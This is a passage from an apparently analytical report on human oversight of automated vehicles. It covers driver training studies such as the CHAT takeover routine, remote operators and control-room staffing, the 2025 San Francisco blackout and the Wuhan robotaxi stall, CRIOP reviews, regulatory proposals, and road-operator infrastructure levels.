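| Their own duty | Watching the road constantly at Level 2, responding to takeover requests at Level 3 | The duties of someone who drives the whole time |
| Their own reaction time | Needing six seconds to put down a phone and start steering | Spotting hazards while already driving |

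Reaction time is probably the hardest of these to teach, because it depends on what the driver is doing when the takeover request comes. A driver who responds quickly on a test track may conclude that they will always be that fast.

Governments can change the driving test, and Britain's now includes following a satnav, according to the RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020). But a new test would not reach the 40 million or so people who already have a British licence. One-off tests are also limited because some people drive well for the examiner but less safely once they have a licence, a problem raised at the workshop behind *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*.

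Drivers learn some of what they need from experience, but they can also pick up bad habits. Greatbatch and colleagues cite research in which drivers came to understand a Level 2 system better over their first six months with it, but still not as well as drivers who had received brief formal instruction. In *Towards Future Driver Training* (Large, Shaw and Burnett, 2020), 49 people each made five trips in a simulated Level 3 car. They got better at handling the car after a takeover, but became complacent about tasks such as keeping track of the surrounding traffic.

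### The CHAT routine

The same three researchers at the University of Nottingham then designed a routine for taking over from a Level 3 car. Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, call it CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover":

1. Check yourself, then look for hazards and check all the mirrors and the blind spot.
2. Assess your position, the road, the situation and what you will have to do next.
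3. Take over the controls.

They hope that drivers will eventually do this as automatically as "mirror, signal, manoeuvre".

Twenty-five experienced drivers, mostly staff and postgraduates at the university, took part in a test of the routine, but one was excluded after admitting to playing with the simulator. Eleven of the remaining drivers spent 15 minutes on a narrated slide presentation that explained the SAE levels and the driver's responsibilities, introduced CHAT and described a takeover shown from above. The other 13 spent 15 minutes reading a manual modelled on Tesla's. Everyone then had a short practice drive that included a takeover.

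The main drive lasted about 20 minutes. The car drove itself along a dual carriageway for about ten of those minutes while people used the phones, laptops and books they had brought. A notice then gave them 60 seconds to prepare, followed by a 10-second countdown. As the notice appeared, another car came up close behind.

| Measure | CHAT group | Manual group |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during automated driving | 37.8 | 15.8 |
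| Mirror checks during the handover | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Drivers who saw the tailgating car | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |
| Time from the notice to the first look at the road or mirrors | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Further time before the driver finally left the other task | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |

After the drive, the manual group trusted automation more than before, while the CHAT group's trust had not changed. The CHAT group also felt more time pressure. Once they were driving, the two groups did not differ reliably in how steadily they kept their lane, how often they corrected the steering or how close they came to other vehicles. Shaw and colleagues attribute this partly to the scenario, in which the surrounding traffic varied between drivers, and to the training, which taught no steering skills.

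The RAC Foundation, which funded the research, announced that the manual group took "almost 10 times longer to pay full attention to driving", but the original figures do not support this. The foundation cites the 11.2 and 1.8 seconds, which differ by a factor of about six and cover only the period when drivers were dividing their attention. The claim may be a misstatement of "almost 10 seconds longer", since the difference is 9.4 seconds. Counting from the notice, the manual group took 32.5 seconds to leave the other task for good, 3.6 times as long as the CHAT group's 9.1 seconds. On average, both groups had finished well before the minute was up.

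A factor of 3.6 is still large, and noticing a tailgating car matters to someone about to change lanes. But the training told people to check their mirrors, and the researchers counted mirror checks during the same visit of about an hour, so the result shows only that people followed a recent instruction. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people would still follow it months later. In their earlier week-long study, drivers kept using their phones and books longer each day after being told to prepare.

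The groups were also small. Five of the CHAT drivers and three of the manual group were not doing another task when the notice appeared. If the averages for leaving the other task exclude them, those averages are based on six CHAT drivers and ten people in the manual group.

CHAT suits planned handovers, such as one before a motorway exit. With a 7-second warning, the average CHAT driver would not yet have looked at the road. These drivers knew that they had a minute and would probably hurry in an emergency, but 7 seconds is hardly enough to check the mirrors and blind spot and assess the situation. The training also told drivers that they were responsible for the vehicle throughout and should keep track of the traffic. This is stricter than the SAE definition of Level 3, under which nobody has to watch the road before a takeover request. It is probably safer, but it removes some of the benefit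 of a Level 3 car.

### Later experiments

*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two American experiments, each with 60 trainees, that tested whether better knowledge leads to better decisions. In the first, everyone learned what the automated systems do, how to switch them on and off, and where they fail. One group also answered questions and received feedback, and another also learned about distraction and overtrust. In the second, people either watched a demonstration or practised, on video or in a real car.

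Every kind of training improved knowledge. Feedback helped most in the first experiment, and training in a real car worked better than video in the second. The participants then drove a simulator and met situations that the automation could not handle reliably. No kind of training made them significantly better at deciding to switch it off. This shows that a higher score on a knowledge test is weak evidence of safer driving. It does not show that training is useless, because every participant had received some.

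A short explanation may work better than a long one. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, gave 36 people with no experience of automation either an owner's manual, a brief illustrated guide or practice in a simulator. The guide improved their understanding of the systems' limits most. In real driving, its readers switched on adaptive cruise control 1.45 times as often as the manual group, and lane keeping 1.4 times as often. The researchers consider this part of a safer pattern of use because these drivers also recognised more of the situations that called for manual control. More frequent use is not a safety benefit in itself, particularly as IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

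Training on one car may not carry over well to another. For *Exploring ADAS driver training in driving academies*, Kim, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026) interviewed 14 instructors who had taught a three-and-a-half-hour course in Belgium, Germany, Slovenia and Spain that combined theory with practice on a track and on public roads. Instructors said that trainees, especially older ones, struggled to apply what they had learned because their own cars had different buttons, menus and names for the same function. Some suggested teaching older people one to one in their own cars. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, a survey of 287 users, found that drivers understood adaptive cruise control better than newer functions, which differ between brands and can change with a software update.

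The instructors thought the course gave people confidence and corrected overreliance. They are well placed to notice what confuses drivers, but they were judging their own teaching, and Kim and colleagues did not measure how the trainees drove afterwards. These studies measured knowledge, glances, use of the systems and instructors' opinions, none of which can substitute for a count of crashes.

### Whether training can overcome inattention

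The main objection to training is that people are bad at supervising a car for long periods, and no course can change that. A driver may know that a Level 2 car needs constant supervision and still stop paying attention after half an hour of uneventful motorway, for the reasons given in the discussion of driver monitoring. If a car is safe only when its driver's attention never lapses, training will not make the design acceptable.

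Some drivers, though, look away because they misunderstand the automation. One of Kim and colleagues' instructors described a trainee who switched on lane assistance and adaptive cruise control in heavy traffic and then went on social media because he thought the car was driving itself. Others did not realise that adaptive cruise control may fail when the car in front brakes hard. Training can correct both misunderstandings and also help drivers meet the tracing condition.

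Training therefore addresses mistaken trust better than it addresses boredom. It would help most alongside a driver monitoring system and in cars that leave the driver enough to do.

Formal training could also make blame less fair. A manufacturer could point to a driver's certificate as proof that the driver knew the risks, even if no amount of knowledge would have let the driver react in time. Mukherjee, Parekh and Tayal (2025), in *Certified to Drive*, ask why drivers get a disproportionate share of the blame when automation fails, and propose mandatory certification as part of the answer. Certification might instead increase drivers' share of the blame unless the law also holds manufacturers responsible for designs that demand too much attention.

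### Who would provide, pay for and enforce it

Most compulsory schemes for private drivers are still proposals, so the payers and enforcers below are the likely ones.

| Method | Who would pay | Who could enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook | Manufacturer | Nobody, in practice | Many owners do not read it |
| Instruction at purchase | Dealer or manufacturer | A regulator, as a condition of sale | Misses private sales and borrowed cars |
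| Simulator session | Driver, employer or insurer | Licensing agency or employer | Makes some people sick and may not match their car |
| Tutoring in the car | Manufacturer | The car's software, by keeping automation off until the driver finishes | Could distract the driver |
| Licence endorsement | The state at first, then drivers through fees | Licensing agency and police | Police cannot easily see whether automation is on |
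| Repeated assessment | Driver, employer or insurer | Licensing agency or insurer | Costs recur, and the content has to follow software updates |

Dealers provide instruction unevenly when they sell a vehicle. In one study cited by Greatbatch and colleagues, more than 75% of participants had received some instruction from a dealer, but less than 17% described it as formal. Participants in their own focus groups rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff. Instruction at purchase would also miss many people who drive vehicles they don't own. In about two in five vehicles involved in fatal crashes in the United States, the driver was not the registered owner.

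Tutoring in the car has the best evidence that people will use it. Greatbatch and colleagues lent drivers a Ford Mustang Mach-E for a 107-mile (172 km) trip and did not tell them to use the training materials. Every driver had a flip-book. Half could also watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive lessons at set points on the route. More than 80% of those offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and drivers were significantly more likely to use these lessons than the video or the flip-book.

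The team chose quiet, straight stretches of road for the lessons, which a carmaker could not do for every customer's journey. The study also did not test whether the lessons made anyone safer.

Drivers could also get training through their employers. An instructor told Kim and colleagues that individual training was too expensive for most private drivers, and others suggested starting with people who receive a company car. A German instructor said that fleet managers in Germany already have to explain a car's features and safety information when they assign it. Employers can also require training before handing over the car.

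For everyone else, Mukherjee and colleagues want American states to produce short official guides and then require drivers to earn a certificate through both theory and practice. They suggest that insurers could give certified drivers a discount, as 37 states already require them to do for approved defensive driving courses, or refuse to cover drivers without a certificate. Drivers would renew the certificate every few years or after a major change to the system. Mukherjee and colleagues concede that states would face substantial costs and that rural drivers might struggle to reach a course. Their argument that certification would reduce crashes relies largely on comparisons with pilots and commercial drivers, who train for far longer than private motorists would accept.

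The Delft workshop went further and called for continuous assessment. This could mean regular check-ins, or driving evaluations that change with the software. Training would come in modules, like the courses some professionals take to keep their skills current. A car with a driver monitoring system already collects some of the necessary evidence, such as how many warnings a driver triggers. Using that record to decide who may switch on the automation would cost little, but it would raise the privacy objection to cabin cameras again. Drivers could also pass by learning how long they can look away without triggering a warning.

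### Loss of manual skill

People who rarely drive manually may become worse at it. They may also have to take over when driving is hardest, in heavy rain or at confusing roadworks, because automation cannot handle those conditions. In his foreword to the CHAT report, Steve Gooding of the RAC Foundation draws the lesson from pilots that the less often they are likely to do a task, the more they need to train for it.

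The Delft experts feared this loss of skill but offered no measurements of it. In the Nottingham group's week-long study, drivers steered unsteadily and varied their speed in the first ten seconds after a handover. This is not evidence of lost skill, though it is sometimes mistaken for it, because the drivers drove regularly, had given up control of the car for only minutes, and improved over the week. Measuring a loss of skill would require following drivers for years and comparing those who use automation heavily with similar people who do not.

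New drivers may never acquire manual driving skills if they use automation too early. The instructors in Kim and colleagues' study wanted novices to master basic driving before learning to use automation, typically after about six months. This was a professional judgement, as they had taught the course only to experienced drivers. Regulators could apply it by delaying a licence endorsement for automation until a new driver had enough manual practice. Established drivers could maintain their skills by driving some trips manually or practising rare emergencies in a simulator.

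### Test drivers and remote operators

People who supervise automated vehicles for a living can face stricter rules. California's 2018 testing regulations required test drivers to have held a licence for three years and to have no more than one point for traffic violations. The regulations barred anyone who had caused a crash that injured someone, or who had been convicted of driving under the influence in the previous ten years.

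The company also had to train its test drivers in the automated driving system, with practice at the wheel beside an experienced instructor, and in defensive driving, including how to recover from hazardous situations. The instruction had to match each driver's experience to the maturity of the technology, presumably so that a beginner would not supervise an early prototype.

The same regulations were less specific about remote operators in tests with nobody at the wheel. These operators needed the right class of driving licence. The company had to certify that they had completed enough training to do the job safely, but it largely decided for itself how much was enough.

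Germany's 2022 regulation on autonomous vehicles required the "technical supervisor", who can approve a manoeuvre or deactivate a vehicle from outside, to have a driving licence and either an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering. California's entry rules concentrated on driving history rather than technical knowledge. Recruits who meet either set of requirements still need training on the system they will supervise, because a clean record or a degree does not teach them what a particular vehicle fails to detect. To meet the tracing condition, the employer also has to make clear what each person is responsible for.

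Professional drivers have limited attention too, as the crash of Uber's test car in Tempe showed. Remote operators have only the information that the cameras and data link provide, which makes it harder to understand a problem quickly.

Calvert and colleagues link accidents on ships with dynamic positioning to poor training, but also to poor alarms and to operators' poor understanding of how the whole system worked. Training operators well therefore solves only part of the problem if their control room is confusing. Employers also need to know how their operators perform when bored. An unannounced drill near the end of a quiet shift, with a fault the operator has not seen before, would show this better than a driving record or a degree.

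## Remote operators and control rooms

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take over when the automated driving system cannot determine what to do. Companies therefore employ remote operators, who usually sit in a control room and help one vehicle after another.

### Advising a vehicle and driving it

In remote assistance, an operator gives the vehicle information or advice, such as a path around a lorry that is blocking the lane. The automated driving system still steers and brakes, and can reject the advice. In remote driving, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance. The Law Commission (2023), which reviews the law in England and Wales, reports that people already drive vehicles this way at mines, ports, warehouses and farms. Remote driving is particularly useful where sitting in the vehicle would be dangerous or uncomfortable.

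In early 2026 Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and six other companies described their remote operations in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator. The table combines these letters with the delay figures in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office. The delay is the time, in milliseconds (ms), a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and operator.

| Company | What operators may do | Where they work | One-way delay |
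|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path | Nevada | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive | Texas and California | Not given |
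| Waymo | Advise | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | United States | At worst 333 ms |

Tesla's operators can take direct control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). The company says this lets them move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo's more limited tool prompts a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

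About half of Waymo's operators work in the Philippines, though only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. None of the other six companies uses operators abroad. In August 2026 the trucking company Bot Auto also committed to using operators based in the United States (Guthrie, 2026, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*). All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help.

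People disagree about how much of the driving a remote adviser does. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, points out in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a vehicle can be "in charge" of the driving while a person still performs part of it. The newsletter Changing Lanes treats remote assistance as ordinary support, like a taxi driver radioing the dispatcher about a confusing situation. That comparison is fair for simple requests, but an automated vehicle may not be able to see when the adviser is wrong, as a taxi driver can with a dispatcher.

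### One request for help

Motional's letter describes what happens when a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. Together with Waymo's account of how it assigns requests, it gives this sequence:

1. The car detects a situation that it cannot resolve with confidence, and stops.
2. It sends a request, with information about the scene and a proposed plan.
3. Software assigns the request to a free operator. At Waymo, this has to be someone certified for that type of request.
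4. The operator approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blocked area.
5. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment. If something is in the way, it does not proceed.
6. The car carries out the manoeuvre, and the operator becomes available for another request. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the company may send staff to the car.

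Waymo says its operators answer a car's request in seconds on average. The cars also send requests when they could proceed without help, and they resolve the vast majority before an operator replies.

The companies rely on the fifth step to catch bad advice, but it sometimes fails. The NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after an operator gave the car incorrect information. The check works well when a cyclist is in the planned path, because the sensors can detect the cyclist. It offers less protection when the car requests help because it cannot interpret what it has detected. For example, if the car cannot determine whether a bus is loading children, it has little information to check the operator's answer against.

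This makes the tracing condition hard to meet. The operator may assume that the car will reject a mistake, while the engineers may assume that the operator will not make one. The Irish Times (2025) asks whether the technology company, the employer or the individual would be to blame if bad advice from a support centre led to an accident. To meet the condition, someone must know how far the car relies on the operator's answer and accept responsibility for that reliance before a crash happens.

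### Delay and lost connections

Suppose someone is remotely driving a car at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), over a connection with the delays Motional reported, when a pedestrian steps into the road. Motional itself does not allow remote driving.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the operator | 0.30 s | 4.2 m |
| The operator reacts and brakes | 1.00 s (assumed) | 13.9 m |
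| The command reaches the car | 0.08 s | 1.1 m |
| Total before the brakes act | 1.38 s | 19.2 m |

The connection delay accounts for 5.3 of the 19.2 metres. At Tesla's limit of 16 km/h, the same delay would add only 1.7 metres, which is a good reason to restrict remote driving to low speeds.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance, where the vehicle remains responsible for avoiding collisions. It also criticises Waymo because signals take longer to reach the Philippines, but the difference is a tenth of a second and operators take several seconds to answer, so delay is a weak argument against employing people there. A more serious question is whether they know American roads well enough. They hold Philippine driving licences, though Waymo says it trains them in local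 US road rules.

If the connection fails completely, the vehicle has to operate without remote help. Motional's cars perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and Waymo's are designed to keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. This works when the car can still find a safe path, but a car that requested help because it could not get past an obstacle may have to stay where it is.

### Seeing a scene through cameras

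An operator who receives a request has to understand a street they may never have seen. Zoox's operators can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up, and see what it plans to do. They cannot lean forward to look past a parked van or ask a police officer what a gesture meant unless the vehicle provides a way to do so.

*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 articles on the supervision of automated systems. It reports that people find it harder to form an accurate picture of the situation when they work remotely, and that experienced operators are better at prioritizing when several alarms sound. This evidence comes largely from a study of ships monitored from shore.

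A remote operator who switches from a street in Phoenix to one in San Francisco may also need time to adjust, but the takeover times measured in drivers do not show how much.

Companies can reduce this burden by asking the operator a narrow question. Confirming that a lane is closed requires less understanding than choosing a path through roadworks. However, an operator who concentrates on the question may miss something else in the picture that changes the right answer.

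Long shifts add to the difficulty. Aurora's operators work 12-hour day or night shifts. A typical shift at Tesla has 7.5 hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, in addition to lunch. Several companies ban phones from the control room, and Waymo lets tired operators log out while its software reassigns their work. These precautions are sensible, but none of the letters reports whether operators make more mistakes towards the end of a shift.

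### How many operators a fleet needs

In February 2026 about 70 operators were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo (2026). This works out at one operator for every 43 vehicles. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles request help and how long each request takes:

Average number of busy operators = requests per hour × hours per request

Waymo keeps its request rate confidential, so this estimate assumes that each vehicle sends one request an hour and that an operator spends 30 seconds on it. The fleet's 3,000 requests would then take 25 hours of operator time every hour, keeping an average of 25 of the 70 operators busy and leaving 45 free.

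The number of busy operators varies by chance. If vehicles send requests independently, its standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, in this case 5. More than 40 operators would rarely be busy at once, and all 70 almost never would be. One person can serve many vehicles on a normal day because the vehicles seldom need help at the same moment.

During a power cut, requests are no longer independent. Suppose 829 vehicles reach dark traffic signals and send requests within the same minute. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 operators can answer 140 a minute, and the last vehicle waits about six minutes. If each takes two minutes because the scene is confusing, they can answer only 35 a minute, and the last vehicle waits about 24 minutes. By then, some of the vehicles answered first will have reached another dark signal and sent a new request.

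Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that every operator may handle every request and that the rest of the fleet needs no help.

It is better to reduce the number of requests than to call in more staff to shorten the queue, because the queue may block a junction before they arrive. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, after it improved the car's ability to change lanes and avoid obstacles. A company can also take vehicles off the road before the queue grows. Zoox says it monitors its operators' workload and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

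### When a fleet stops together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion in some places. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the cars coped fairly well at first, but the requests overloaded the operators as the blackout continued into the evening.

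*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing, reports that 829 Waymo cars in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes between noon and 11 p.m., or almost two per car. In 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or tow trucks retrieved cars in 62 cases, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo told KQED that first responders had to move a car in two cases, but the city recorded at least four.

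Waymo's phone line for first responders was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., so the suspension did not clear the streets quickly.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, because a software rule produced the confirmation requests. Waymo says it introduced the requests as a precaution when its service was small. In Calvert and colleagues' terms, they were a safety buffer. They made sense when one car needed confirmation, but created a new danger when hundreds of cars sent them at once.

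The city's dispatchers had already called the same line five times on 8 June 2025, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. After the blackout, Waymo updated its software to give cars information about power cuts and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents. At a city hearing in March 2026, it could not say how many people it had added. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because of problems that included junctions where someone directs traffic by hand. Police had directed traffic this way during the blackout.

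A stall in the Chinese city of Wuhan had a different cause. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the technology company Baidu, stopped on the city's roads. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and said that nobody was hurt (Caixin Global, 2026). The stall trapped some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the cars did not pull over and that some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides.

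Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the police blamed a "system failure", though the investigation was still under way. Extra operators would have made little difference if the fault left the cars unable to move or communicate. The episode also casts doubt on the assumption that a vehicle will reach a safe place when its support fails. China then suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

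On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again, this time in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some cars ran out of battery while they waited and blocked the road for hours. A remote operator can't move a car with a flat battery, so a company also needs enough people and tow trucks nearby.

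### CRIOP and the SINTEF project

Much of the detailed guidance comes from other industries that have run control rooms for decades. CRIOP is a Norwegian method for reviewing the design and operation of control rooms and control systems. *MAS*, a project plan from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, reports that the oil and gas industry has used CRIOP since 2003. Shipping companies also use it, and the European Space Agency has adapted it for space operations.

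A CRIOP review brings together people who design, operate and check a system. They compare the control room with good practice, using a list of questions on topics such as displays, alarms and responsibilities. Then they work through scenarios, usually by plotting each person's and each system's actions along a timeline. This helps the group see what an operator knows at each moment and whether there is enough time to act.

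For a robotaxi company, a scenario could start with a power cut at rush hour. The timeline would include the cars, the operators, the shift manager, the emergency dispatchers and the tow trucks. The group could ask who notices that requests are rising, who is allowed to suspend the service, and what happens to cars that are already waiting. The scenario has to include the whole fleet, because reviewers who followed only one car through a dark junction would find nothing wrong.

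SINTEF updated CRIOP as part of MAS, a research project on meaningful human control. The team reviewed accident investigations and other literature, interviewed experts and held workshops. In *Bakgrunn og resultater fra MAS prosjektet*, Johnsen, Aminoff and colleagues (2025) define meaningful human control as the combined ability of people, technology and organisation to remain under human control and avoid accidents, given human abilities and limits. This definition is closer to an engineering requirement than tracking and tracing are, and it puts less emphasis on who should be held responsible for the result.

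The project's main recommendations are:

- Involve specialists in human abilities and limits from the start of a design.
- Develop people's readiness to use a technology at the same pace as the technology itself.
- Apply established standards to displays and alarms.
- Check regularly how people do the work in practice, as opposed to how managers imagine it, including work done by contractors.
- Let staff report problems without fear of punishment.

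The project also ranks safety measures. Removing a hazard comes first, followed by replacing it with something safer and adding technical barriers. Procedures and training come later. By this ranking, enabling cars to cross dark junctions safely on their own is better than hiring operators to help them. A company would still need operators for situations its engineers did not foresee.

*Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, an Ocean Autonomy article based on related work by some of the same researchers, warns that a means of intervening is not enough without the time to use it. During the blackout, Waymo's operators could advise each car, but the queue kept them from doing so in time.

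Johnsen and colleagues conclude that poor design of systems and working routines seems to cause 40–60% of accidents. The Ocean Autonomy article gives 40–50% of "adverse events", so the figure is a rough estimate. The CRIOP method changed little, with about 20 questions added and about 10 removed. Equinor, a Norwegian energy company that has long used CRIOP, regards the revised method as an important result, but its support is not evidence that the method prevents accidents.

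The guidance also needs some adaptation for road vehicles. The researchers drew on aviation, road traffic and metros, but the oil industry started the project, and CRIOP's main users still work in oil and gas. Staff in an offshore control room watch the same installation for years and learn how it usually behaves, whereas a robotaxi operator may see a street for ten seconds and never again. Advice on alarms, workload and fatigue should transfer fairly well, but advice that assumes operators know the site will not.

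### Wansley's proposal

Matthew Wansley, a law professor at the Cardozo School of Law, proposes a way to regulate this work in the essay *Backroom Drivers*, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026). Wansley calls both remote assistance and remote driving "remote facilitation" and considers both critical to safety. Wansley wants regulators to look for unreasonable risks before they cause harm, but to let companies choose how to manage them. The essay proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing.

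An adversarial audit would presumably have inspectors look for weaknesses, for example by giving operators misleading scenes or cutting a connection. Waymo has already had a less adversarial audit. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that its practices matched the industry's own guidance on remote assistance. Waymo announced the audit in November, a month before the blackout. Following the guidance evidently did not ensure that the company could handle hundreds of simultaneous requests.

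Emergency simulations address that gap more directly. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that after a failure in a blackout, regulators should require proof that a company can handle an earthquake. A simulation could send a control room several hundred requests at once and measure how long the last vehicle waits. It should also include calls from first responders, which may come at the same time.

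Emergency geofencing, which keeps vehicles out of a defined area during an emergency, would reduce both the number of requests and the number of cars in the way. Vehicles already inside would still need a way out.

The case for flexibility is strong because companies' systems differ. A rule requiring one operator for every 20 vehicles would be wasteful for a fleet that rarely needs help and could leave too few operators for one that needs it constantly. The right number also changes as the software improves. A limit on requests for help could be worse, since it would give companies a reason to let vehicles proceed without help in unclear situations. Regulators can avoid some of these problems by requiring a result and letting companies choose how to achieve it. California, for example, requires companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

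Flexibility works only if regulators can check the results. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told The Irish Times that companies should have to explain what they are doing and why they think it is safe. So far, companies have kept the most useful figures confidential, including how often vehicles request help and how many vehicles each operator may serve. Competitors could learn from these figures, which is a reason to withhold them from the public but not from regulators. Without them, regulators cannot calculate when a control room will be overwhelmed.

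## What road operators do

A road operator is the public or private body that runs a road. Its staff work in a traffic management centre, where they watch cameras and traffic sensors, change the speed limits on electronic signs, and close lanes and tunnels. They usually know when a contractor is about to close a lane, which a robotaxi company may not. They do not own the vehicles and cannot steer them, so they can influence them only through the road and the information they publish.

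### Influencing a vehicle from the road

Many automated vehicles rely on cameras to find lane markings and read signs. *Road infrastructure support levels for automated driving* (Carreras, Daura and colleagues, 2018) recommends markings that reflect well and electronic signs that sensors can read. It also recommends reference points in places such as tunnels, where satellite positioning is poor, so that vehicles can work out exactly where they are.

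An operator can send much of the same information digitally. A traffic signal can broadcast by radio which light is showing and when it will change, so the vehicle does not have to recognise the light in bad weather or poor lighting (Alkim and Guy, 2024, *Call 2020 Impact of CAD on Safe Smart Roads Final Programme Report*). In a power cut, the light and the broadcast would both stop unless the signal had a backup supply.

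Lane closures and lower speed limits are traffic rules, so they apply to automated vehicles like any others. Most other messages from a traffic management centre are only advice. In 2023, CEDR, the association of Europe's national road directors, published a study of traffic management for automated vehicles. The study's basic principle is that only the automated driving system decides whether it can handle the conditions. The researchers did not expect traffic centres to switch automation on or off, and saw no sign that vehicles would follow a centre's advice on how to drive. A centre that let a car cross a solid line to pass double-parked vehicles, as in the earlier example, would therefore have a larger role than they foresaw.

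C-Roads, a European platform that coordinates communication between roads and vehicles, has defined a message for telling vehicles which SAE levels the road operator considers unsuitable on a given stretch or lane. The specification describes the message as "strictly guidance", so an authority would need a regulation to keep automated vehicles out of a foggy tunnel. CEDR's researchers would prefer rules on how a vehicle must drive in such a place, with each system determining whether it can comply.

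### The ISAD levels

Infrastructure Support for Automated Driving (ISAD) is a five-level scale for rating the digital information that a stretch of road supplies to vehicles. Carreras and colleagues, who worked for the Austrian road operator ASFINAG and the Spanish operator Abertis Autopistas, proposed it in 2018.

| Level | Name | What the road supplies | How often the vehicle needs a connection |
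|---|---|---|---|
| E | Conventional infrastructure | No digital information. The vehicle has to recognise the road layout and signs itself. | Never |
| D | Static digital information | A digital map with permanent signs. The vehicle still has to recognise traffic lights, short-term roadworks and electronic signs. | Occasionally, for map updates |
| C | Dynamic digital information | Current speed limits, warnings, incidents and weather, as well as the map | Every few seconds |
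| B | Cooperative perception | The positions and movements of surrounding traffic, measured by roadside sensors | Many times a second |
| A | Cooperative driving | Advice on speed, lane and the gap to the vehicle ahead | Many times a second |

In an example from AustriaTech, a typical level A message would advise a vehicle to use lane 2 because of a construction site 500 metres ahead on lane 1.

The levels apply to sections of road. A busy motorway junction might reach level A while the motorway on either side is level C and nearby country lanes offer no support. ISAD levels are also independent of SAE levels, so a Level 3 car does not need a level B road. The original ISAD scale does not show where each driver-assistance system can be used safely, although Calvert and colleagues describe it that way in their white paper. A level C road can have worn markings, and a car may drive well on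 a level E road.

More recent definitions are looser. FAME's *Infrastructure support levels for automated driving (ISAD)* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, lists several possible dimensions, including the physical condition of the road, wireless coverage and readiness for particular levels of vehicle automation. *Classification of Roadway Infrastructure and Collaborative Automated Driving System* proposes a rival five-level scale. If operators grade their roads by different criteria, a carmaker cannot rely on a road's letter grade alone and has to check which data each road provides.

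### Warning a vehicle that it is about to leave its operational design domain

Suppose a car's automated driving system needs at least 200 metres of visibility, and there is a fog bank 2 km ahead. The car's own sensors cannot measure the fog from that distance, but a roadside weather station can. The warning then works as follows:

1. The station measures a visibility of 120 metres.
2. The road operator or a service provider sends this value to the car, with its location and time.
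3. The system compares the value with its operational design domain and finds that the fog bank lies outside it.
4. The system plans another route, or asks the driver to take over before the car reaches the fog.

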